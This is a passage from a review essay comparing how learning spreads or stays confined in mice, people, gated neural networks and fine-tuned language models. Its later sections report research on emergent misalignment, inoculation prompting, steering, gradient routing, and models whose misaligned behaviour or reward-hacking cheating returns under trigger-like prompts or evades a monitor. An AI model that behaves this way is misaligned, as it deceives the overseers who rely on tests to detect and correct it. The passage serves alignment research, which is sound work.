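Reactivation can also spread a lesson to a memory that was originally separate. In *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days*, Zaki, Pennington and colleagues (2024) let mice explore a neutral context, then gave them a shock in a different one two days later. Mice given a strong shock (1.5 milliamps) froze more in the neutral context than in one they had never seen, but mice given a weak shock (0.25 milliamps) did not. The fear had therefore spread to the earlier memory more than to unfamiliar places in general. It did not spread to a neutral context that the mice first visited two days after the shock.

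Recordings from the hippocampus suggested how the fear had spread. During the rest period after the strong shock, cells from the neutral memory joined cells from the shock memory in bursts of activity, more often while the mice were awake than while they slept. When Zaki and colleagues disrupted hippocampal activity during this period, the mice still feared the place where they had received the shock, but the fear no longer spread to the neutral context. The spread therefore depended on activity after the lesson had ended, which an update calculated only from the moment of the shock would not capture.

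### Learning a gate with a Hebbian step

Artificial networks let researchers test what a gate contributes while the rest of the learning rule stays the same. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 100 hidden ReLU units on two tasks. Each input consisted of a small picture of a blurred spot and two units that indicated the current task. The correct answer depended on the spot's horizontal position in the first task and its vertical position in the second.

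With ordinary backpropagation, the network learned both tasks if the examples were mixed. If it trained on one task and then the other, it applied the second rule to both. Flesch and colleagues first fixed this by setting the connections from the task units by hand, so that they pushed half the hidden units up in the first task and down in the second, and did the reverse to the other half. Backpropagation trained all the remaining weights, and the network no longer forgot the first task.

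They then let the network learn the gate. Each training example led to two updates:

1. Backpropagation changes all the weights to improve the answer.
2. Oja's rule, a form of Hebbian learning that keeps weights from growing without limit, changes the connections from the task units to the hidden units.

For one hidden unit, the second update is

Δw = η y (x − y w)

Here x is the pair of task signals, w is the unit's pair of weights from the task units, y is its total input before the ReLU, and η is the learning rate.

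Suppose training on the first task gives a hidden unit task weights of (0.8, 0), and a picture adds 0.2 to the unit's input. The first task's signal is (1, 0), so the total input is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and the unit is active. In the second task, Flesch and colleagues use a centred signal, (−0.5, 0.5). The same picture now gives a total of −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the ReLU outputs zero.

Because the unit is silent, backpropagation leaves its incoming and outgoing weights unchanged while the network learns the second task. With η = 0.1, Oja's rule changes the task weights by about (0.007, −0.010). The second task's weight becomes negative, which inhibits the unit further during that task. Other units develop the opposite pattern, and the two tasks come to use largely separate groups of units.

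The network still performed the first task almost perfectly after learning the second. But the method needed a careful balance between the two learning rates, 0.0377 for backpropagation and 0.00021 for the Hebbian step. The network also forgot more when it trained longer on each task, though even at twice the original length it forgot less than it did without the Hebbian step. It also had a clear task signal, which real situations may not provide.

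#### Matching people's mistakes

Flesch and colleagues compared the model with people who had learned which trees would grow in two gardens. Leafiness mattered in one garden and the number of branches in the other. Some people learned one garden at a time, and others switched between gardens at random. Everyone then took a test that mixed the two gardens and gave no feedback, and those who had learned one garden at a time were more accurate. A network trained with ordinary backpropagation did worse when it learned one garden at a time, because it forgot the first garden.

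The Hebbian gate explains how a learner can avoid forgetting, but not why mixed training should be worse. Flesch and colleagues therefore made the task signal sluggish, carrying over part of its value from earlier trials:

signal used = (1 − α) × current signal + α × previous signal used

If α is 0.5 and the task switches after a long block, the signal changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) instead of to (0, 1). Frequent switching therefore blurs the two tasks. When the network trained in blocks for 200 trials per task, like the people, it developed separate units for the two tasks. In a version with high α, these made up 41.3% of the hidden units. With mixed training, 99.4% of the units in that version did not distinguish between tasks.

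The full model reproduced the advantage of blocked training and a typical mistake after mixed training, using one compromise rule for both gardens. This rule works for trees that suit both gardens or neither, but fails for the rest. Flesch and colleagues chose the sluggishness and the amount of random choice to resemble the human data, so the match is less impressive as a prediction. The result shows that a gated network trained mainly by backpropagation can behave like people in this task, but not that the brain learns this way.

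### Gating without a local learning rule

Nicolas Masse, Gregory Grant and David Freedman had already combined gates with backpropagation in 2018. Their method, context-dependent gating, silences a different random set of hidden units for each task, typically about 80% of them. A connection between two hidden layers can change only if the units at both ends are active, so about 4% (0.2 × 0.2) of these connections can change during any one task.

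Gating protects early lessons well when there are only a few tasks. A connection that the first task uses has a 69% chance (0.96⁹) of staying closed throughout the next nine tasks, but only about a 2% chance over the next 99. Flesch and colleagues note that gating alone was no longer enough as the number of tasks grew. Masse and colleagues solved this by also limiting changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

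In 2022, Abhiram Iyer and colleagues used a model of dendrites to let each unit learn its own gate. Each unit has several dendritic segments that respond to a context signal, and the selected segment scales the unit's ordinary output:

output = (w · x) × σ(d)

Here d is the selected segment's response to the context, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the ordinary output is 2, a d of 3 reduces it to about 1.9, and a d of −3 reduces it to about 0.1. The network then keeps only its most active units. Because different contexts select different units and segments, training in one context leaves the weights used in others mostly unchanged.

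| Model | What sets the gate | What trains the other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch and colleagues, first version | The researchers, by hand | Backpropagation |
| Flesch and colleagues, learned version | Backpropagation and a Hebbian step | Backpropagation |
| Masse and colleagues | A fixed random choice for each task | Backpropagation |
| Iyer and colleagues | Dendritic segments trained by backpropagation | Backpropagation |

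Gating and locality are therefore separate properties. These gated networks confined lessons even though a single overall error determined the changes to most of their weights. The Hebbian networks of Essex and colleagues and of Li and Choa used local learning rules without gates, and they lost earlier memories.

A gate could also block useful transfer between closely related tasks. Separating Flesch and colleagues' two tasks did no harm because the tasks gave the network little opportunity to reuse what it had learned. A gate confines a lesson only if the context signal differs between situations where the lesson should apply and those where it should not. If the brain represents giving bad medical advice and giving bad financial advice as the same context, "advising someone", a gate based on that context would let the lesson spread from one to the other.

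## Confining a fine-tuned behaviour to one context in language models

Flesch and colleagues' gates worked because every training example included a signal for the current task. Fine-tuning data often has no such signal. An example of bad medical advice, for instance, looks like any other conversation with an assistant. When researchers add a signal, backpropagation can tie the behaviour to it, but often less tightly than standard tests suggest.

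### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Two teams developed the method separately in 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate it with a model that learns two harmless habits at once:

1. Each training example is a maths question in English with a correct answer in Spanish, all in capital letters.
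2. The researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the question and leave the answer unchanged.
3. They fine-tune the model on these examples in the usual way.
4. They remove the instruction and ask the model unrelated questions.

GPT-4.1 learned both to answer in Spanish and to use capitals when its training included no instruction about either habit. After training with an instruction about Spanish, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect, so the model rarely used capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

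Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less to correct. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the error signal at that output is 1 − p. To use invented numbers, suppose the model would answer in Spanish 2% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The instruction then reduces the error signal for Spanish from 0.98 to 0.05. It doesn't mention capitals, so if the model would use them only 2% of the time, their error signal stays at 0.98 and backpropagation mostly teaches the model to use capitals.

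On this explanation, an instruction works only if the model already associates it with the behaviour. To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction. A similar association between the name Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment in models that Tan and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes in art and music. A single instruction describing the model as malicious greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still showed the narrow behaviour without the instruction. A placebo instruction, worded much like an effective one but with no mention of flawed code, did not help.

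In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on cheating in code, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the coding test, every training answer passed the one visible test case but failed others. Models whose training prompts asked for such code later wrote correct programs more often than models trained without the request. With two of the four requests tested, they also did better than the original model, perhaps because they had still learned syntax and how to follow instructions.

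Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the original model did not follow the instructions at all, so the researchers could not use this check. Wording also mattered in ways that are hard to predict. For example, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in one instruction made it much less effective against sycophancy.

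### A cue in purely harmful data

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* tests whether a cue can confine a lesson when training includes no good behaviour for contrast. Its author, Rohan Saxena, fine-tuned three open models only on bad medical advice. Every question ended with the same formatting instruction, which was unrelated to medicine or harm, and every answer followed it.

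At baseline, 9.5% to 23.5% of answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned. After training with the cue, the rates depended almost entirely on whether the test questions included the cue.

| Model | Misaligned answers with the cue | Misaligned answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2% | 1.0% |

Adding good medical answers without the cue made little difference, so the models did not need contrasting examples to learn to confine misaligned answers to conversations with the cue. In those conversations, they still gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to medicine, about as often as after ordinary training.

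The misaligned behaviour was less well confined after training on risky financial advice than after training on reckless sports advice. Without the cue, 6% to 16% of answers were still misaligned after the financial training, compared with 1% to 3% after the sports training. According to Saxena, this is because ideas such as risk and investment are involved in much of a model's general knowledge, while advice about a particular sport is easier to separate. The finance and sports rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each comes from only 80 answers, so small differences between them mean little.

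Saxena argues that the models respond to the meaning of the cue rather than its exact words. In Qwen, two rephrased versions of the formatting instruction still led to misaligned answers 10.0% and 11.2% of the time, about half the rate for the original. But both versions kept the original's key words, so this test doesn't cleanly separate meaning from wording.

### Limiting outputs, activity or weights

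Other defences act on different parts of training.

| Method | What it does during training |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | Limits how far output probabilities move from those of a safe model |
| Feature-distance penalty | Limits how far internal activity moves |
| Interleaved examples | Adds ordinary examples that a broadly harmful model would fit badly |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction that already calls for the behaviour |
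| Preventative steering | Adds internal activity that already produces the behaviour |
| Gradient routing | Limits which weights certain examples can change |

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared four of these defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*: the two penalties, steering and interleaving. They tested whether each one prevented broad misalignment, still allowed the narrow lesson, left harmless tasks easy to learn and kept answers coherent. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had shown with their narrow medical model that a KL penalty can do the first two. But the best results overall came from interleaving ordinary examples that an aligned model predicts much better than a misaligned one does.

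#### Preventative steering

Preventative steering does with internal activity what inoculation prompting does with words. During training, researchers add a multiple of a persona direction v to the activity h in one layer, and they stop adding it afterwards:

h used in training = h + εv

Steering a model towards the bad behaviour during training can protect it by reducing how far training pushes the model's own activity in that direction. If fitting the training text requires an activity of 3 along the persona direction and the model's own activity is 1, the error is 2, so training pushes the activity up. If steering adds 2, no error remains. If it adds 4, the total is too high by 2, and training pushes the model's own activity down. Steering away from the direction makes the error larger, which fits Drake and Eberstadt's finding that such steering increased misalignment.

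Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured how the gradient pushed activity along an "evil" direction in Qwen2.5-7B during training on openly malicious answers. Without a defence, the gradient pushed activity further towards "evil". Steering reversed this push, and inoculation prompting brought it close to zero. The push only partly explains how these defences work, because removing that component of the gradient weakened steering's protection but left inoculation's intact.

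The model's "evil" score, out of 100, was 91.9 after undefended training, 37.5 with steering and 31.5 with inoculation. Both defences also interfered with a harmless lesson. When the same training answers were all in capitals, the undefended model later used capitals for 99.4% of its letters, and the defended models for about half. Some of the protection may therefore come from the defended models learning less overall. Steering had a clearer advantage when the model was already malicious. After further training on malicious data, the score was 61.0 points lower with steering than with no defence, and 0.7 points lower with inoculation using three alternating instructions.

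#### Gradient routing

Gradient routing leaves the prompt and the activity alone and restricts where the weight changes go. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, froze a model and gave it two sets of new units, one to keep and one to delete after training. A monitor flagged answers that it recognised as cheating. In simplified form, the updates were:

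- kept units: gradient from unflagged answers
- removable units: gradient from unflagged answers + 2 × gradient from flagged answers

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle that allowed three kinds of cheating, only one of which the monitor could detect. When they penalised flagged answers instead of routing the training updates from those answers to removable units, the model gave up the detectable kind but cheated in another way about 26% of the time. With routing, the reward still favoured the detectable kind, so training did not push the model towards the others. After the researchers deleted the removable units, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero. On puzzles that made cheating impossible, the model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

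Ward and colleagues also trained the kept units on separate coding problems that did not allow cheating, which might have produced the same benefit by itself. But when they repeated the experiment without routing, the final model still cheated about 22% of the time. Inoculation and steering reduced cheating less than routing did, although inoculation did as well as routing when only half the puzzles allowed cheating.

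Of these methods, routing is the closest to the brain's gating and to Masse and colleagues' artificial gates, because it determines which connections a lesson can change. A lesson can still spread through any weights it is allowed to change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that the original form of gradient routing did not cover every layer and still let the restricted data change some of the matrices that write a layer's results. Ward and colleagues' version closes both gaps. They measured cheating rather than emergent misalignment, so their results don't show how well routing would confine a harmful persona.

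### Conditional misalignment

A model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In their earlier experiments, both classroom wording and Python formatting triggered it. They also found it after mixing in good data, after later training on good data and after inoculation.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. In one version, 20% of the recipes were for seafood and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers reworded three of the questions to mention the sea or fishing, between 1.4% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. These answers were not about poisoned fish, so the lesson had spread to new subjects within its context.

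Later training on good data left much less misalignment. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with coding-style instructions. This was about ten times the rate without those instructions, but only around ten answers in 2,400. The problem was larger in MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, where up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some tests of the model as an agent after safety training on conversations.

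A surprisingly wide range of prompts could bring out unwanted behaviour in inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction describing it as malicious. Instructions to be honest or truthful could later bring misaligned answers back, although they did not have this effect on the original model. In another experiment, they inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*. In the conversation format that evoked the persona, a model fine-tuned without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time, but almost always did so when given the training instruction again. Some also did so when given an instruction with the opposite meaning.

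The hidden behaviour may be part of how inoculation works. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can reduce its loss both by changing a model's general tendencies and by changing its behaviour in particular contexts. The defences reduce the general change but leave some of the context-specific change. In a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani, which Dubiński and colleagues cite, the instructions that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use also triggered it most strongly when they were used again.

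The effect was weaker when the training answers were closer to what the model would have written anyway. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for them. When another model had written the training answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned when the training instruction was present. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the rate was 11.6%, and related instructions no longer caused any misalignment. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on written reasoning as well as answers also reduced misalignment. With the training instruction present, the rate was 3.1%, compared with 6.3% after training on the same answers alone.

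Both conditions are common in reinforcement learning, which may explain why inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments. However, those tests left out the training instruction, so they could have missed misalignment that depends on it.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back when the model's internal activity for it resembles its activity for the inoculation context. The prompt's wording alone does not predict this. The similarity in activity may be why an instruction with the opposite meaning can trigger the behaviour. "Never do this" and "always do this" refer to the same behaviour and could evoke similar activity.

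### When the prompt change does the work

Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that some apparent successes may have little to do with what the inoculation instruction means. Any fixed text in the training prompts can become a cue for everything the model learns, wanted or unwanted. If the test prompts lack that text, all the lessons look weaker. They call this conditionalization.

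In the small network with inputs for author, code and medicine, when the author input had an activity of 3, training on a code question changed the output for a medical question 0.9 times as much as the output for the code question. Suppose every training prompt also contains an irrelevant sentence, represented by a fourth input with an activity of 3, so that the training input is (3, 1, 0, 3). The table shows the changes in output after one training step, relative to the change for the training input.

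| Test question | Input | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Code, with the sentence | (3, 1, 0, 3) | 1.00 |
| Code, without it | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 0.53 |
| Medicine, without it | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 0.47 |
| Medicine, with a related sentence | (3, 0, 1, 1.5) | 0.71 |
| Medicine, with the original sentence | (3, 0, 1, 3) | 0.95 |

Without the sentence, the change falls from 0.9 to 0.47 for medical questions, and it also falls for code questions, to 0.53. The spread is therefore 0.47 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.9, the same as before. Someone who tested only medical questions without the sentence might mistakenly conclude that the sentence had confined the lesson. To measure spread fairly, researchers need to test both domains with the same kind of prompt.

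Riché and Warncke looked for this effect in seven experimental set-ups based on the two original papers. In five of them, irrelevant training instructions, such as a fact about Venus, suppressed at least some of what the models learned, but in the Spanish-and-capitals experiment such instructions made the habits spread more. Fixed inoculation instructions weakened wanted lessons as well as unwanted ones in six of the seven set-ups. When Riché and Warncke used many rephrased versions of the inoculation instructions, so that no fixed text could act as a cue, the wanted lesson usually recovered, but the unwanted one often did too.

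Other results show that an arbitrary cue is often not enough to confine a behaviour. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the "evil" score was still 97% of its undefended level with random sentences and 95% with neutral instructions. They also found, however, that changing the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) between training and testing removed most of the misbehaviour that remained after inoculation or steering. Saxena's neutral formatting cue confined misalignment almost completely, perhaps because it also determined the form of every harmful answer and was therefore easy to learn.

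Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of inoculation's effect, though how much varies between set-ups. They don't reject the earlier findings, and their tests used relatively weak models with one training run per data point. Conditionalization alone also doesn't easily explain Tan and colleagues' insecure-code result. Their inoculated models kept writing insecure code without the instruction, but an indiscriminate cue should have weakened that behaviour too.

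### Attempts to narrow the trigger

If leaks come from prompts that resemble the training instruction, one remedy is to show the model how to behave under such prompts. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested this with data in which 95% of the examples combined a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, while the other 5% were clean, showing only the wanted one. They put the inoculation instruction on the mixed examples and various other instructions on the clean ones, including some that told the model not to misbehave. They also repeated the clean examples until they made up 25% of training.

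With this method, the unwanted behaviour leaked less than with standard inoculation across six combinations of model and behaviour, and the models kept more of the wanted behaviour on average. Broad misalignment after training on harmful advice was also lower. Repeating the clean examples does not fully explain the improvement, because standard inoculation with the same repetition did less well. Mislabelling harmful answers as clean increased leakage substantially, but the reverse error had little effect. The models still misbehaved when a prompt explicitly asked them to.

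In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried a cue with no previous meaning. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents describing the token as the marker of a special mode in which AI systems may behave unsafely. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in every prompt.

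Without the token, the model later gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that saw the same prompts but not the documents. On broader tests, the misalignment rates were 17% and 41%. But the rate of risky advice rose to between 38% and 51% when the prompt described the mode with an ordinary English word of similar meaning, depending on the word. Before the risky-advice training, the same prompts had produced no risky advice. The documents had to give the token a meaning for it to work as an explanation, and that meaning probably connected it to other words.

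The method was also no better overall than ordinary inoculation prompting, and it did not work consistently in a smaller model from the same family. *Inoculation Adapters* (Dymkiewicz et al., 2026) avoids a verbal cue. Researchers first train one adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour and freeze it. They then train a second adapter on the mixed data while the first is active. They remove the first adapter before using the model, so there is no training instruction that later prompts could resemble.

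### Context and the comparison with people

All these experiments used backpropagation, yet the lessons ranged from broad to almost completely confined to one context. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula, a cue changes how much the activity for two inputs overlaps. It can also change the size of the error, as an inoculation instruction does. Both effects could occur under other learning rules. Hebb's rule would give the same table for the four-input network, including the leak through a related sentence. Lessons learned through a local rule in a larger network might therefore leak in similar places, wherever two contexts evoke similar activity.

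The results also complicate the comparison with people. Someone who learns to cut corners at work does so in a particular building, among particular colleagues and under pressures that are absent at dinner with friends. The brain's gates can use all these differences. A fine-tuned model is usually trained and tested in the same plain chat format. If the person's lesson stays at work and the model's lesson spreads, the reason may be the context available to each rather than the learning rule.

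## People and networks given the same sequence of tasks

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, made a fairer comparison by pairing each of 305 people with a network that followed the same sequence of trials. Their results challenge the common view that new learning overwrites old knowledge in networks but not in people.

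### Learning where plants grow

Participants learned the summer and winter locations of six fictional plants on a ring. They first gave a plant's summer location and saw the correct answer, then did the same for winter. The winter location was always a fixed angle from the summer one, for instance 120° clockwise, so participants who worked out this rule could infer one from the other. They never saw the correct winter location for one plant, so their winter answers for it showed whether they had learned the rule or only memorised locations.

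The experiment had three phases, each with ten rounds of all the plants in both seasons:

1. In task A, participants learned six plants under rule A.
2. In task B, they learned six new plants under rule B. Nothing announced the change except the new plants.
3. In the retest, they returned to the task A plants, with feedback only for summer.

Rule B was identical to rule A for 103 people (the Same group), differed by 30° for 101 (Near) and differed by 180° for 101 (Far).

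Holton and colleagues scored each answer as 1 minus its error divided by 180°, so random guesses average 0.5. Transfer is the change in winter accuracy from the last round of task A to the first round of task B. Interference is the probability of using rule B in the retest, which they estimated from how closely each person's answers clustered around each rule.

The interference analysis left out 28 people who never adopted rule B, 21 of them in the Near group. For everyone else, interference works much like the spread ratio. A value of 1 means rule B carried over completely to the task A plants, and 0 means it did not carry over at all.

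### More transfer and more interference

Similar rules brought more transfer and more interference in both people and networks, but the differences between groups were much larger in networks.

| Difference between groups | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, Same minus Far | about 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Transfer, Near minus Far | about 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Interference, Near minus Far | about 0.20 | about 1 |

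Near networks applied rule B to the old plants almost every time, while Far networks went back to rule A. Many people in the Near group also switched to rule B, but many others did not.

The measured contrast between people and networks is exaggerated because the networks repeated each person's schedule 100 times. By the end of training they made almost no errors, whereas people's winter accuracy averaged between 0.81 and 0.87. After the 180° change, the networks began task B by applying rule A, which put their answers on nearly the opposite side of the ring, while people's first answers were scattered, as if they had abandoned the old rule and started again.

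#### Why the 180° rule left the old one intact

The networks had two layers of weights and no activation function, and they learned by gradient descent. Each plant had its own input unit, so any sharing between plants had to happen in the hidden layer.

A simplified network with two hidden units shows how. Suppose that after task A, a plant's hidden activity points towards its summer location, and the output weights rotate this direction by 120° to give the winter location. A new plant starts with hidden activity near zero. If feedback puts its summer location at 40°, one training step moves its hidden activity slightly towards 40°. Its winter output now points to 160°, as rule A predicts, even though the network has received no winter feedback for this plant.

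Winter feedback then also pushes on the hidden activity, after passing back through weights that undo the 120° turn. If rule B is 150°, the correct winter location is 190° and the push is towards 70°, only 30° away from the summer push. Two pushes of strength 1 then add up to 1.93, so the new plant quickly joins the existing hidden code. The network corrects the remaining error by changing its output weights. The old plants also use these weights, so their winter locations shift too.

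With a 180° change, the summer and winter pushes point in opposite directions and cancel, so the network has to build a separate hidden code for the new plants, starting from very small weights. This fits the learning curves of the Far networks, which were flat at first.

Holton and colleagues confirmed the separation by finding the plane that best described the hidden activity for each task. The angle between the two planes was 0° in the Same and Near networks and 90° in the Far networks. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) proposes a similar explanation for why forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity, which is that a network reuses units that specialised in the first task when it could have used inactive ones.

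Gradient descent does not guarantee this separation. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back into themselves, on the same 305 schedules. A single network that started from very small weights showed substantial interference in the Far condition as well as the Near one. Interference stayed low when the two tasks had separate groups of hidden units.

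The trade-off does not require backpropagation. *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* describes a network with local, spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Learning one sequence in this network could help or harm another, depending on how many elements the two shared and how long each block of training lasted.

### Lumpers and splitters

The Near group's average combines two kinds of learner. Of the 80 people in this group who learned rule B, 38 (47.5%) mostly used it when they returned to the old plants. Holton and colleagues call these people lumpers, and they call the other 42, who went back to rule A, splitters.

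The researchers reproduced much of this difference by changing only the networks' starting weights. Small random weights in the first layer lead to rich learning, in which the hidden layer develops a compact code for the structure of the task. Large weights lead to lazy learning, in which the hidden layer stays close to its random starting code and most of the useful learning happens in the output weights. The standard deviation of the starting weights was 0.001 in the rich networks and 2 in the lazy ones.

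| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy at the start of task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy for the plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy for summer locations in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Angle between the two tasks' hidden codes | not measured | not measured | 0.5° | 75° |

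Lumpers transferred more to the new task and were better at applying the rule to the plant without winter feedback. Splitters were better at remembering summer locations, which participants could not work out from a rule. They also more often remembered whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the experiment (90% of the time, compared with 76% for lumpers), so lumpers were not simply paying more attention.

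Interference was 1.0 in the rich networks and 0.20 in the lazy ones, although both learned the same examples by gradient descent. Because a network trained by backpropagation can keep two lessons apart, the fact that a person does so is not evidence of a local learning rule.

The lazy networks showed little interference, but they also generalised poorly. Their accuracy for the plant without winter feedback was 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They had memorised most locations without learning much of the rule, so they had little of rule B to carry back to the old plants. Splitters did better than the lazy networks, but they generalised less well than lumpers within task A.

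Holton and colleagues tried other ways of reducing interference, including replay, separate modules and protection for important weights, but lazy learning matched the splitters best. The match is only behavioural, since the study did not record brain activity, and starting weight size has no direct biological counterpart. The study also did not test whether the same people would be lumpers in another task.

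Brain scans suggest that rich learning does not have to cause interference. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) scanned people who judged trees by their leaves in one context and their branches in another. Activity in frontal and parietal areas resembled that of rich networks, which represent the relevant features of the two tasks along perpendicular axes. But a coloured frame indicated the current task in that experiment, and Holton and colleagues' learners had no such cue. A gate like the Hebbian one described earlier would also need one.

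Language models start fine-tuning from pretrained weights, so the results for random starting weights may not apply to them directly. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the distinction between rich and lazy learning to fine-tuning and finds that a regime between the two can generalise best on some tasks.

### When a shared structure slows people down

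Similarity can also make it harder to learn two tasks at once. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) recorded the magnetic fields from the brains of 54 people as they learned to predict whether seeds would grow. For one kind of seed, the answer depended on the amounts of water and sunlight, and for the other, on the seed's position on a map. The two tasks alternated throughout training. For half the participants, both tasks had the same underlying pattern of answers, while for the rest the patterns differed.

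The researchers expected the shared pattern to help, but people who had it answered correctly 60% of the time during training, compared with 67% in the other group. At first, their brain activity was similar for corresponding points in the two tasks. By the final test, this relationship had reversed, as in the other group, and the difference in accuracy was no longer statistically significant. This fits the idea that people gradually learn to separate overlapping tasks, although the recordings do not show that the separation caused the improvement.

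Menghi and colleagues suggest that the training schedule explains why task similarity slowed learning in their study but sped it up in Holton and colleagues' experiment, where people finished one task before starting the next. A later experiment in *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference* (Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this. Mixed training made similar tasks harder to learn than different ones, while training on one task at a time helped with similar tasks, but only when people learned the water-and-sunlight type of task before the map task.

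### Matching a human lesson to a fine-tuning run

Comparing a person's lesson with a model's requires matching more than the training schedule. People saw each plant's winter location ten times per task, and the networks saw it 1,000 times. In one set of experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o saw each of its thousands of insecure-code examples only once. Equal numbers of repetitions would not make the comparison fair. It would be better to match how well each learner has mastered the lesson, as in a fair comparison of learning rules. Variety matters too, because six plants are much easier to memorise than thousands of different programs, and memorising makes a general rule less necessary.

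A learner's experiences between lessons could also change the result. Someone who picks up a bad habit at work still spends evenings with family and friends, while narrow fine-tuning often contains only bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations so that the code made up only 20% of the training data. GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, but only under instructions that resembled the coding data. A person's bad habit might similarly seem confined to work if researchers never tested it elsewhere with reminders of work.

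People in an experiment also know that it is artificial, so they have little reason to apply a rule about fictional plants anywhere else. Violent video games are a more familiar example of practising something in a setting that people know is not real. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth...*, combined 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of only 0.059 between aggressive game play and later aggression, which is about 0.3% of the variation in aggression. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* cites other meta-analyses that found significant increases in aggression, but also reports that the typical effect is not large.

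These correlations suggest that knowing a setting is fictional may help to keep what people practise there from affecting their behaviour elsewhere. They do not measure spread, because they do not show how much players learned inside the game, and young people often choose which games to play. Unlike these players, a model fine-tuned on insecure code usually gets no sign that the examples are an exercise. A fair comparison would tell both learners that the task is an exercise, or tell neither.

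The delay before testing matters for people but not for a model whose weights stay fixed after training. Holton and colleagues retested people in the same session, which lasted about 35 minutes on average. *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (Kühn, Kugler and colleagues, 2018) gives reasons to think that the short-term effects of violent games come mostly from priming, in which recent exposure makes related thoughts easier to call to mind. Researchers who test people immediately could mistake this temporary state for a lasting lesson. A lesson can also spread further with time, as in the mice that feared a safe place 16 days after a shock but not one day after it. Researchers would therefore need to test people after several delays.

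The largest mismatch may be in what the lesson is about. Putting a plant 30° from its correct location is a mistake about a rule and isn't evidence of how a person treats others, whereas emergent misalignment is a change in conduct. Models can also spread harmless lessons, as the one trained on old bird names did, so researchers could fine-tune a language model on the plant rules and compare it directly with Holton and colleagues' participants. To compare conduct, they would need to observe how people who had practised a harmful habit, such as giving careless advice, behaved in an unrelated situation.

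## Fear that spreads beyond its cause

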